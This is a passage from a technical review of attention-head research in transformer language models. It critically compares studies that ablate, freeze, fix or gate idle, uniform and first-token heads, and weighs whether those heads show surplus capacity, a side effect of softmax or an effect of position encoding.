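Luo and colleagues then kept the uniform heads but gave them a local pattern, taken from the most local head in the layer or averaged over several. They changed about 10% of the heads in each of the first two layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that is two heads per layer, or four of the model's 784. They report that accuracy usually rose by 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points across seven models, but their detailed results are more mixed. In 70 comparisons, covering five benchmarks and both versions of the local pattern,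 accuracy rose in 56 and fell in 11, and only 25 of the gains were in the stated range. Most of the benchmarks had 1,000 questions, so a gain of 0.6 points means six more correct answers.

The local pattern itself may not explain much of the improvement. Giving the uniform heads a scattered pattern raised Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for the averaged local pattern. Replacing the patterns of randomly chosen heads would show whether the improvement depends on choosing uniform heads, but Luo and colleagues don't report that test.

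The swap also doesn't test whether the head can be removed, because the head still passes on values, though now from nearby tokens instead of all earlier ones. Even a solid gain would show only that the model can do without the uniform attention pattern on these benchmarks.

The reverse swap, which gave local heads a uniform pattern, had much larger effects. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 51% to 0% on TruthfulQA, from 51% to 2% on the logic benchmark LogiQA and from 93% to 7.5% on GSM8K. TruthfulQA and LogiQA were multiple-choice, so scores this far below guessing suggest that the model no longer produced usable answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less, falling from 88% to 64.5% on GSM8K. Local heads attend to nearby tokens, as previous-token heads do, so these results suggest that not every regular-looking pattern is dispensable.

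### Comparing the results

The two studies of idle heads give consistent results where they overlap. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could zero 8.6% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, selected by first-token weight, before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. Sok and colleagues removed 12.5%, also selected by first-token weight, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. In the first study, selecting heads by relative output length raised the share that could be zeroed to 17.1%, but the selection changed with every question, so nobody has shown that those heads could be removed permanently.

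Only Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report a comparison with random heads. Sok and colleagues show that their ranking preserves multiple-choice accuracy better than two rankings based on weights, but this doesn't show that it beats random selection, because a poor ranking can do worse than chance. First-token heads are also concentrated in later layers, which often tolerate pruning better, so the best control would remove as many random heads from each layer as the tested method removes.

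A related experiment suggests that depth matters more in some models than in others. Sok and colleagues also removed whole layers, including their feedforward networks, choosing them either by average BOS weight or by working backwards from the end of the model. With 12.5% of layers removed from Gemma-3-4B, accuracy was 0.589 using the BOS ranking and 0.439 when removing from the end. With 25% removed from Llama-3.1-8B, removing from the end did better, at 0.426 against 0.390.

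Uniform heads have had the weakest tests so far. Luo and colleagues masked them in only one model and didn't measure perplexity, and the other two groups didn't select heads for even attention. A stronger experiment would remove uniform heads one at a time and together, using both zero and mean ablation, and compare them with random heads from the same layers. It would also use long texts. In a short prompt, a uniform head's running mean covers only a few words, and other heads may be able to supply the same information.

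## Replacing computed attention with a stored pattern

Ablation removes everything a head does. Freezing its pattern removes less, because the head uses stored weights *P* instead of computing them from queries and keys, but still reads its values from the current text. Its output at position *i* changes by

$$\text{error}_i=\sum_{j\le i}\left(P_{i,j}-A_{i,j}\right)v_j$$

The error from freezing the attention pattern is zero for a perfect previous-token or uniform head, even if the model would fail without the head. The error can also be small when the weights change, if attention shifts between tokens with similar value vectors. For a head that attends only to BOS, freezing the pattern is the same as mean ablation, because the BOS value never changes.

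### Translation models and BERT

In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) fixed the attention patterns of seven of the eight heads in each encoder layer before training. Three of these heads attended only to the current, previous or next token. The other four spread their weight over the earlier tokens, the later tokens or the whole sentence, favouring one end.

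The model with fixed heads scored 24.63 BLEU from English to German, compared with 25.02 when all eight heads were learned, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. A model with one learned head per layer and no fixed ones scored 23.87, so the fixed heads helped. They helped most when training data was limited. They raised the score from 26.15 to 29.16 from Vietnamese to English, with 133,000 training sentences.

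Raganato and colleagues then switched off one type of head at a time in the trained English–German model. Although the previous-token and current-token patterns were equally fixed, switching off the previous-token heads lowered BLEU by 3.05, while switching off the current-token heads raised it by 0.12.

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaced learned self-attention in both the encoder and decoder with fixed Gaussian patterns, and the resulting model translated about as well as a fully learned one. Uniform patterns in the encoder gave worse translations. The decoder still used learned cross-attention to the source sentence, however. A decoder-only model has no cross-attention, so fixing all of its self-attention would leave it with no learned attention.

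In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention pattern in pretrained BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models with its average over many texts. They left the rest of each model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. Replacing every pattern lowered scores on six tasks by 8% on average, while replacing half made little or no difference.

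They also compared average patterns with removing all the heads. These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model:

| Task | Original | Average patterns | Heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
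| Grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The average patterns kept nearly all the benefit of attention for finding names. They kept only a quarter of it for judging whether one sentence follows from another, probably because the positions of the words to be compared change from one example to the next.

Replacing computed attention hurt the prediction of hidden words more than it hurt these tasks. In models trained to predict hidden words, the logarithm of perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues think these models were too specialised in word prediction to adapt, since the rise was only 0.44 for ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so its performance had less room to fall. Scores on classification tasks may therefore understate how much a language model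 depends on computed attention weights.

### Freezing heads halfway through training

Li and colleagues tested freezing in decoder-only models. Their main model had 124 million parameters and 144 heads, and they trained it on 2.46 billion tokens of educational web text in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Halfway through training, they recorded every head's attention pattern on 32 texts and ranked the heads by how much their patterns varied between texts. They replaced the patterns of the least variable heads with their means and discarded those heads' queries and keys. They then continued training the model, including the frozen heads' values and output projections, so that it could adjust.

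A full pattern for 4,096 tokens contains about 8.4 million weights, so they stored an approximation made from two vectors of 4,096 numbers each. One vector, α, has a number for each absolute position, and the other, ρ, has a number for each distance:

$$P_{i,j}=\frac{\exp\big(\alpha(j)+\rho(i-j)\big)}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp\big(\alpha(k)+\rho(i-k)\big)}$$

If both vectors are zero, the pattern is uniform. A large α(1) produces a first-token head, and a large ρ(1) produces a previous-token head. A head can also combine the two patterns. For example, if exp(α(1)) = 6, exp(ρ(1)) = 2 and all the other exponentials are 1, the fourth row is 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1.

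Two vectors can't reproduce every pattern, so Li and colleagues rejected a head if its mean pattern diverged from the approximation by more than 0.2 nats per row. If the mean put all its weight on one token, for example, the approximation would have to give that token at least 82%. This limit doesn't test whether the head's pattern is stable, because a pattern that changes completely from text to text can still have a mean that is easy to approximate. The limit made little practical difference in their main comparisons, where no selected head exceeded 0.16 nats and using the approximation instead of the full mean changed the final perplexity by less than 0.014%.

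### What freezing costs

The table shows how much freezing raised the final perplexity, averaged over three training runs. Li and colleagues trained separate models for each text length.

| Text length in tokens | 25% of heads | 50% of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.77% | 2.49% |
| 8,192 | 0.58% | 2.06% |
| 16,384 | 0.45% | 1.79% |

At 4,096 tokens, a rise of 0.77% is an increase from 23.86 to 24.05. Freezing twice as many heads more than triples the increase, because the second quarter of the ranking contains heads with more variable patterns. With 25% of heads frozen, each training update was only 1.056 times as fast, since a frozen head still has to average its values.

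The effect of freezing depends on which heads are frozen. In a second set of runs, freezing the 25% of heads with the lowest variance reduced performance by 0.66%. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer, each with its own mean pattern, reduced it by 1.28%.

The details of the stored pattern mattered less. When Li and colleagues gave the low-variance heads random values of α and ρ, perplexity rose by 0.77%, compared with 0.66% for the mean patterns in the same training run. The random patterns were only slightly broader than the attention they replaced, which helps explain the small difference. Random vectors of the kind they used produce patterns with a normalised entropy of about 0.88, while the selected heads, most of them in early layers, were at 0.84. Training the stored patterns further lowered perplexity by only 0.01%.

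Timing had a much larger effect:

| Training completed when heads are frozen | Final rise in perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

Freezing these heads' patterns always does immediate damage, but further training repairs most of it. When the patterns are frozen in a finished model without further training, perplexity rises by 8.17%. This increase measures how much the model uses the changes in the patterns from one text to the next. The figures under 1% show that a model can learn to work without those changes. The 8.17% figure is the relevant one for claims about heads in an existing model.

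### Why the steadiest heads aren't the cheapest to freeze

When Li and colleagues froze 25% of the heads, performance fell by 1.07% if they selected the heads by forward KL and by 0.67% if they selected them by variance, even though forward KL measures changes in diffuse patterns better.

The error formula suggests why. If all the values are perpendicular and have length 1, the average squared length of the error equals the summed variance of the weights. The earlier head, which spreads its weight evenly over 500 of 1,000 tokens in one text and over the other 500 in the next, has a forward KL of 0.69 nats, but its error has length only 0.03 because each weight differs from the mean by 0.001. Another head puts all its weight on one token in 95% of texts and on a different token in the rest. Its pattern is steadier, with a forward KL of only 0.20 nats, but freezing it disturbs the residual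 stream about ten times as much, with a typical error of 0.31.

In this example, the first head's output has a length of only about 0.045, so the stored pattern gets much of it wrong. Value vectors in real models often share a component, which an average preserves better. Even so, a head that adds so little might be just as easy to remove as to replace.

Predicting the damage from freezing each head separately isn't enough to choose which heads to freeze, either. Li and colleagues ranked heads by how much freezing them changed the direction of the residual stream. This predicted the immediate damage from freezing a single head better than variance did. But after they froze a whole set of heads and continued training, the damage was 0.79% for heads chosen this way, against 0.67% for heads chosen by variance.

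### Freezing compared with removing

Li and colleagues compared freezing heads with two kinds of pruning. The first removed the same heads they froze. The second, labeled gradient-based in the table, estimated how much scaling each head's output slightly up or down would change the model's loss, then removed the heads with the smallest effect. The table shows the rise in perplexity over a model with ordinary attention.

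| Model and time of change | Heads | Equal budget of | Freeze | Remove same heads | Gradient-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M, halfway | 25% | Tokens | 0.66% | 0.81% | – |
| | 25% | Time | 0.46% | 0.11% | – |
| | 50% | Tokens | 2.50% | 3.03% | – |
| | 50% | Time | 1.91% | 0.98% | – |
| 124M, two-thirds through a longer run | 25% | Tokens | 1.60% | 2.02% | 1.34% |
| | 25% | Time | 1.48% | 1.74% | 1.05% |
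| 1B, halfway | 25% | Tokens | 0.51% | – | 0.67% |

When the models train on equal numbers of tokens, freezing always works better than removing the same heads, so the values these heads pass on are useful even with a stored pattern. But at 25%, keeping the frozen heads prevents only about a fifth of the performance loss from removing them, so the rest of the model can learn to replace most of what they do.

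When heads are changed halfway through training, removing them works better than freezing their attention patterns at equal training time, because removal also skips computing and averaging values. With 25% of heads removed, the model completed about 5,270 updates, compared with 5,110 when they were frozen, and the extra training more than made up for the lost heads. In the longer run, however, freezing heads worked better than removing the same ones, even at equal training time.

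Gradient-based removal did better than freezing in the small model under both budgets. In the comparison at equal time, it removed only 19 to 21 of the 36 heads selected by variance. Many heads with steady patterns were therefore worth keeping, and some with variable patterns could be removed. Li and colleagues likewise treat low variance as a sign that a head's weights can be fixed, not as a general guide to pruning.

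The result reversed at one billion parameters, where freezing did slightly better than removal. This comparison rests on a single pretraining run, with the number of training tokens held equal. Updates take less compute with removal, so it could still do better given equal training time.

In one run, Li and colleagues trained the small model without the 36 low-variance heads from the start. It reached a perplexity of 22.68, compared with 23.05 when they removed the heads two-thirds of the way through training. The full model averaged 22.56. Much of the increase in perplexity from late removal therefore seems to come from taking away heads that the model has learned to use.

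### Recalling pairs

Perplexity averages over many easy predictions, so Li and colleagues also tested recall. Each text lists pairs of symbols and later repeats the first symbol of a pair, and the model has to supply the second. They trained the small models from the longer run on 512-token texts with eight pairs, and all of the models learned the task almost perfectly. Then they put more pairs in texts of the same length.

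| Pairs | Ordinary attention | 25% frozen | Same heads removed | Gradient-based removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 32 | 47.5% | 70.8% | 52.3% | 48.0% |
| 64 | 26.2% | 54.4% | 29.0% | 26.6% |

A head with a stored pattern can't find the right pair by itself, because the pair could be anywhere. Other heads must do that, perhaps using information that the frozen heads pass on. But this doesn't explain why the frozen model outperformed ordinary attention, which has the same heads. Patterns based only on position may keep some heads from overfitting to texts with eight pairs.

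The advantage also depended on the set-up. Models frozen halfway through the shorter run reached 28.3% accuracy at 64 pairs (standard error about 4 points), against 23.5% for ordinary attention. When Li and colleagues froze heads in one model that had already learned the task, accuracy at 32 pairs was 48.8%, compared with 60.8% when they removed the same heads instead. With eight pairs spread over 4,096 tokens, both pruned models did slightly better than the frozen one. The result supports testing recall separately from perplexity, but it doesn't show that freezing generally improves recall.

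### Larger models

The one-billion-parameter model had 512 heads and was trained on 19.7 billion tokens in sequences of 8,192. Freezing 25% of the heads halfway through training raised perplexity by 0.51%, and freezing 50% raised it by 2.03%. At the same sequence length, the small model's perplexity rose by 0.58% and 2.06%, so freezing heads raised perplexity almost as much in a model eight times as large. After fine-tuning on three tasks, average accuracy with 25% of heads frozen was within 0.72 points of the original on each task.

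Li and colleagues froze the heads of the already trained Qwen3-4B without training it further and measured its accuracy on five multiple-choice tasks.

| Heads frozen | Average change, chosen by variance | Average change, chosen by forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.37 points | −3.27 points |
| 20% | −1.79 points | −12.11 points |
| 30% | −4.79 points | −12.44 points |

Choosing heads by low variance again worked better than choosing them by forward KL, even though the low-variance heads had less stable patterns. With 10% of heads chosen, their median forward KL was 0.58 nats, compared with 0.30 for the heads chosen by forward KL. The low-variance heads weren't concentrated in the early layers this time. Of the 115 chosen at 10%, 37 were in the first third of the model and 47 were in the last third. Some of those in the last third may be first-token heads.

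A loss of 0.37 points is small, but multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model. When Sok and colleagues pruned first-token heads from the same model, its scores on similar tests barely changed, but its written maths answers collapsed. The 8.17% rise in the small model's perplexity is another reason to measure written answers before concluding that a tenth of Qwen's patterns can be stored with almost no loss in performance.

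### Training without computed weights

When only some heads are frozen, the others still compute their attention weights. Training a model with all of its attention patterns fixed shows how much depends on those other heads.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two models in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*. In the first, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values, but the attention weights still depend on the words, so no stored pattern could replace them. Only the second, MixiT, tests fixed patterns, because every head has a random mixing matrix that is the same for all texts. The table converts the models' log perplexities to ordinary perplexities.

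| Test | Standard | Random queries and keys | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Wikipedia | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| Perplexity, educational web text | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |
| Finding a listed pair | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

The model with random queries and keys can still form induction heads, because its attention weights depend on the words and the rest of the model can adapt to them. MixiT can't, because it mixes the words in a fixed way. It scored 11.2% on finding a pair, close to the roughly 13% expected from picking one of the listed values at random. It did well on sentiment, where a fixed mixture of all the words is often enough.

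Fixed patterns probably hurt language modelling less than MixiT's results suggest. MixiT's matrices are never trained, and their entries can be negative, unlike attention weights. *Synthesizer* (2020) compared random patterns with learned ones, both the same for every text, and reported a perplexity of 50.5 with the random patterns and 40.6 with the learned ones.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025, *Deconstructing Attention*) used learned patterns in models of about 500 million parameters. They computed queries and keys from a fixed input, either random vectors or one particular text, so the patterns could change during training but not with the text being read. In other variants, they computed queries and keys from each word's original embedding, or replaced attention with a feedforward block of the same size, which moves no information between tokens.

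| Change to attention | Perplexity, every layer | Perplexity, alternate layers | LAMBADA, every layer | LAMBADA, alternate layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from random vectors | 84.8 | 39.3 | 1.3% | 22.0% |
| Fixed, from one text | 79.1 | 38.5 | 1.4% | 20.3% |
| From original embeddings | 79.9 | 38.7 | 3.3% | 23.8% |
| No movement between tokens | 993.5 | 45.8 | 0.0% | 20.8% |

The ordinary model had a perplexity of 38.1 and correctly predicted the last word of 22.9% of LAMBADA passages. With fixed patterns in every layer, perplexity doubled and the model almost never predicted the last word correctly. Making the attention weights depend on the original embeddings hardly helped. An induction head needs a key that contains information about the previous word, which a word's original embedding lacks. Some heads therefore need attention weights computed from the outputs of earlier layers,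 not just from the original embeddings.

Xue and colleagues found that using fixed patterns in alternate layers raised perplexity by only 1% to 3%, while blocking all information flow between tokens in those layers raised it by 20%. This gap is much wider than the one Li and colleagues found between freezing and removing half the heads. Li and colleagues removed only the heads with the steadiest patterns and left at least some attention in most layers, whereas Xue and colleagues cut off all attention in half the layers.

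Xue and colleagues also varied how many layers kept ordinary attention. With the patterns based on random vectors, keeping ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers was enough to hold perplexity near 40. When only the last layer, or only the first and last, kept ordinary attention, scores on most tasks stayed close to those of the ordinary model, but accuracy on LAMBADA fell to zero.

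## Whether idle heads mean the model is too large

If a model keeps its accuracy when a researcher switches off a tenth of its heads, it may have had too many. A head can also look idle because softmax forces it to put its attention weight somewhere, or because the position encoding limits where it can attend. The three explanations predict different results when someone changes the architecture and trains a new model.

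| Explanation | Change | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus capacity | Train with fewer heads | Quality holds up, and a smaller share of heads is idle |
| Side effect of softmax | Let a row's weights sum to less than one | First-token attention disappears, with the same number of heads |
| Side effect of position encoding | Use another encoding, or none | The number or location of idle heads changes |

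More than one explanation can be true. Softmax could explain why an idle head attends to the first token without explaining why the head is idle.

### Letting the weights sum to less than one

The most direct test of the softmax explanation removes the division that makes each row sum to one. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* did this in small Llama-style models with 80 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting embeddings. With softmax, 18.2% of heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their weight on 64-token texts. The researchers then replaced the exponential with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. The share of such heads was 30.2% when they still divided by the sum and 0.4% when they didn't, even though they rescaled the weights afterwards to make the counts comparable. The two sigmoid models differed only in the division, so this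 is strong evidence that the division causes the pattern.

In models with one billion parameters, sigmoid attention without normalization lowered the share from 45.1% to 2.5%. But the loss hardly changed, falling from 3.73 to 3.70 in the small model and rising from 3.07 to 3.10 in the larger one, an increase of about 3% in perplexity. If softmax had been keeping useful heads idle, removing the normalization should have helped more.

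In another experiment, the same researchers kept softmax but gave each head an extra key with a value of zero. First-token heads disappeared, and 73% of heads gave the extra key more than 0.3 of their weight. That is four times the original share of first-token heads, but not all of these heads were idle, since a head with 0.3 of its weight on the extra key still has 0.7 left for real tokens.

Next they replaced the zero with a fixed vector and made it longer:

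| Length of the extra value | Heads attending to the extra key | Heads attending to the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

Attention moved back to the first token once attending to the extra key added a large vector. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72 throughout. This fits the idea that heads attend to whichever position lets them add the least, and it shows that using the first token for this barely raises the loss.

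### Gated attention

A gate lets a head do nothing without changing where it attends. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, computed the gate from the current token's vector and multiplied the head's output by it before the output projection:

$$\text{gated head}(x)_i=\Big(\sigma(x_iW_G)\odot\sum_{j\le i}A_{i,j}\,x_jW_V\Big)W_O$$

The sigmoid σ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. If every gate value is 0.01, the output shrinks to a hundredth of its length, so the head no longer has to attend to a token with a short value vector to keep its output small.

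The models had 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and were trained on 400 billion tokens of text. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of all attention. With the best gate, it received 4.8%, and in one layer its share fell from 83% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU and from 52.9% to 55.3% on GSM8K.

| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on first token | Perplexity |
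|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| One for each number in a head's output | 0.116 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| One for each head | 0.172 | 7.3% | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 0.271 | 30.1% | 5.801 |
| Same for every token | 0.335 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

With the gate, the heads probably still do nothing much of the time, and the gate has taken over the first token's role. The gate's average value was only 0.116, so it mostly shrinks the heads' output. Output weights 8.6 times as large would cancel a constant gate of 0.116, but many gate values were close to zero and they varied with the token, which fixed weights can't cancel.

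Most of the gain in quality also seems to have other causes. The gate restricted to between 0.5 and 1 can't switch a head off and left first-token attention almost unchanged, yet it produced nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. The shared gate left four times as much weight on the first token as the gate with one value per head, but reached almost the same perplexity.

Qiu and colleagues point out that a gate also adds a nonlinear step between the value matrix and the output projection, which otherwise act as one linear map. This lets the head compute more. Rescaling each head's output to a standard length is also nonlinear. It added almost no parameters and lowered perplexity to 5.847, achieving two-thirds of the best gate's improvement. Rescaling also largely undoes the effect of a short first-token value, because it stretches short outputs.

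Some of these gates added as many as 201 million parameters. When models of equal size were compared, at 1.7 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens, gating lowered perplexity only from 6.180 to 6.130. In *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) also kept the total parameter count fixed and found a larger gain at 2.9 billion parameters, from 14.14 to 13.81 with a standard form of attention. Gating also helped in the four other designs they tried, but they didn't measure first-token attention.

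First-token attention may hurt performance more on long texts. Qiu and colleagues tested models with and without gates on RULER, a long-context benchmark. At 32,000 tokens, the length the models had been trained to handle, the gated model scored 79.8 and the ordinary one 79.5. When the researchers stretched the position encoding to reach 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. They suggest that first-token attention adapts poorly to the changed encoding, though they don't have a full explanation.

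The effect of gating may depend on scale. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin failed to reproduce it in models of about one million parameters (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 2026). In the same models, changing only the training objective removed almost all first-token attention. Softmax alone therefore isn't enough to produce the pattern, and the task also has to leave heads with nothing useful to add at many tokens.

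### Learned sinks

Some models have a simpler way for a head to attend to nothing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned number in each head's softmax denominator. If *s* stands for the scores and *b* for that number, the weights are

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

The weights on real tokens now sum to less than one, and the rest is discarded. MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same method, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*.

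A learned sink doesn't always remove first-token attention, which suggests that softmax isn't the whole explanation. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that heads in gpt-oss-20b, which has a learned sink, still attend strongly to BOS, particularly in the middle layers. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, tried the same kind of sink in a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. It absorbed most of the spare weight in some heads, but the first token still received most of it in others. The sink also didn't consistently improve perplexity, so MiniMax, the company behind the work, left it out of its final design.

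One proposed reason is that the learned sink has no value vector. A head that attends to BOS can add a small constant vector, while a head that uses the learned sink can only scale down its output. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that gpt-oss still uses BOS to add such a vector. But first-token heads disappeared in the 60-million-parameter models, where the extra key also had a value of zero, so the missing value can't be a complete explanation unless larger models behave differently.

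Another difference that may matter more is that the extra key's score depends on the query, so it can vary from token to token, while *b* is the same at every token. Suppose *b* is 4 and every real token has a score of zero. With 10 visible tokens, the learned sink takes 85% of the weight, but with 1,000 it takes only 5%. To do nothing on a long text, the head has to push the scores of all the real tokens far below *b*. Giving one token a very high score may be easier, and the first token is easy to find.

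These results support the view that softmax causes idle heads to fix on a particular token. They don't show that the heads would be active without softmax. In most of the experiments, the researchers gave heads an easier way to have no effect, and the heads stayed idle that way instead.

### Position encoding in the BLOOM models

BLOOM, a family of open multilingual language models, uses a position encoding called ALiBi. It subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. The size of the penalty depends on the head's number *h*, counted from zero, and on the number of heads per layer, *H*:

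$$\text{score}(i,j)=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt d}-m_h\,(i-j),\qquad m_h=2^{-8(h+1)/H}$$

Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, measured how much weight each head gave to the first token on a diagnostic prompt. In four BLOOM models, between 31% and 44% of heads gave it more than half of their attention weight. These "collapsed" heads were mostly numbered 9 to 15 in the models with 16 heads per layer and roughly 20 to 30 in those with 32. A head's number doesn't normally matter in training, so the position encoding must have influenced which heads collapsed.

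Schallon attributes the collapse to steep distance penalties, but in the paper's own list of slopes, the collapsed heads have the weakest penalties. The last column below gives the factor by which the penalty reduces a token's weight relative to the current token, if their scores are otherwise equal.

| Head (of 16) | Slope | Penalty 100 tokens back | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7071 | 70.7 | almost 0 |
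| 4 | 0.1768 | 17.7 | 0.00000002 |
| 8 | 0.0442 | 4.42 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.0110 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| 15 | 0.0039 | 0.39 | 0.68 |

At position 100, head 0 practically cannot attend to the first token, while head 15 can do so easily. A simpler explanation for the pattern is therefore that heads collapse onto the first token where ALiBi allows them to attend to it.

The heads with steep penalties may be just as idle. If head 0's scores are all equal apart from the penalty, it gives 51% of its weight to the current token and 25% to the previous one, regardless of the text. Schallon's test would classify it as healthy because little of its weight goes to the first token.

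Other evidence also suggests that ALiBi affects which heads attend to the first token more than how many do. In the 60-million-parameter models in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the share of first-token heads was 20.8% with ALiBi, 20.4% with no position encoding, 18.2% with RoPE, and about 33% with position vectors added at the input. The encoding therefore makes some difference, but first-token heads formed with every encoding and also without one, which rules out position encoding as a general cause.

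#### Reviving the collapsed heads

Schallon then tried to revive the collapsed heads in the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model. The method gave these heads new random query, key and value matrices, set their output projections to zero so that they would add nothing at first, and trained only those heads. Training them without the random restart revived none. With the restart, the number of healthy heads rose from 242 to 379 out of 384. The paper's headline figure of 98.7% is this final share of all heads, not the share of collapsed heads that recovered.

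In this count, a head is healthy mainly if it gives the first token no more than half its attention weight. A head with random queries and keys would often pass that test before any training. The training was also short. One version made three passes over about 541,000 tokens of web text, which is roughly 400 updates. In the 60-million-parameter models, first-token heads appeared only after 1,000 to 2,000 much larger updates, so the revived heads might have collapsed again with more training.

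Perplexity is a better sign of whether the heads became useful. Schallon trained one version on a curated collection of philosophical text, code and web pages, and another on C4, a large collection of web text.

| Test text | Original model | Trained on chosen texts | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen training texts | 16.99 | 15.10 | – |
| 12 varied prompts | 21.45 | 28.76 | 29.59 |
| 50 other texts from C4 | 32.42 | 74.11 | 29.30 |

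Each version improved on the kind of text it had trained on and got worse on everything else in the table. Extra training on a narrow set of texts often has this effect, with or without new heads. Schallon interprets the pattern as specialisation rather than lost capacity, which is plausible. But the revived heads clearly didn't make the model better in general.

Another of Schallon's experiments suggests that the gain wasn't specific to collapsed heads. Schallon restarted 18 more heads, 14 of them healthy, and perplexity on the training texts fell further, from about 15.1 to 13.9 after one pass. It was lowest partway through that pass, at 12.7, before the model began to overfit. A fair test would give the same number of healthy heads the same training and compare the two models on new text.

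The revived heads changed the model's predictions and generated text, so a collapsed head isn't permanently useless. Schallon concludes that such heads are dormant, not redundant. But any part of a network can learn something after being randomly reinitialized, so the experiment doesn't show whether the original model lacked capacity.

### Training with more or fewer heads

The effect of changing the number of heads in training depends on what else changes. In many designs, the heads in a layer split a fixed width, so using fewer heads makes each one larger. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (2020) found that adding heads in this setup eventually hurt performance because each head became too small. When head size stayed fixed, performance kept improving as heads were added, though the model also gained parameters.

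Three more recent comparisons held different things fixed:

| Comparison | Heads per layer | What happened to the parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* | 8 to 1 | Same total, with larger heads | Loss rose from 3.73 to 3.78 |
| Qiu and colleagues | 32 to 48 | 201 million more | Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.953 |
| Liu and colleagues | Doubled | Same total, with a smaller feedforward network | Loss rose |

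The model in the second comparison put almost half its attention on the first token when it had 32 heads per layer, yet adding 16 more to each layer still lowered perplexity. If the first-token attention had meant that the model already had more heads than it could use, the extra ones shouldn't have helped. The gain was small, though, and accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. A gate with 1.6 million parameters improved perplexity about three times as much.

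Liu and colleagues' result shows that extra heads aren't worth having if they take parameters from the feedforward network. The researchers didn't test halving the original number of heads and enlarging the feedforward network, so the result doesn't show that the original number was too high.

The first comparison also tests whether a smaller share of heads is idle when each layer has fewer of them. The share of first-token heads was 18.2% with eight heads per layer, 10.7% with four, 13.0% with two and 19.5% with one. The model with one head per layer had only ten heads, so about two of them were first-token heads on a typical text. If surplus capacity caused first-token heads, their share should have fallen steadily as the number of heads was reduced. It didn't, but the models with fewer heads had larger ones, so they didn't have less attention capacity. The test therefore rules out only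 the idea that first-token heads appear because there are too many separate heads.

Li and colleagues came closest to testing for surplus capacity when they left out a quarter of their small model's heads from the start of training, which raised perplexity by only about 0.5%. But they knew which heads to leave out because they had already trained a full model, and they made this comparison only once. The small difference in perplexity could also hide larger losses on particular tasks.

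### Size, training and depth

The share of idle heads doesn't reliably rise with model size or stay roughly the same when only the training changes, as it should if it measured how oversized a model was. Barbero and colleagues found more BOS attention in the larger Llama 3.1 models, but among the BLOOM models Schallon studied, the share of collapsed heads fell from 44% at 560 million parameters to 31% at 7.1 billion. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that 92.5% of heads in Llama 2 were first-token heads at 7 billion parameters and 91.7% at 13 billion.

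Training settings can change the share a great deal without changing the number of heads. These results all come from the same 80-head design:

| Learning rate | Training steps | Loss | First-token heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 20,000 | 3.70 | 32.2% |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 3.73 | 18.2% |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 3.68 | 16.8% |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 3.67 | 6.3% |

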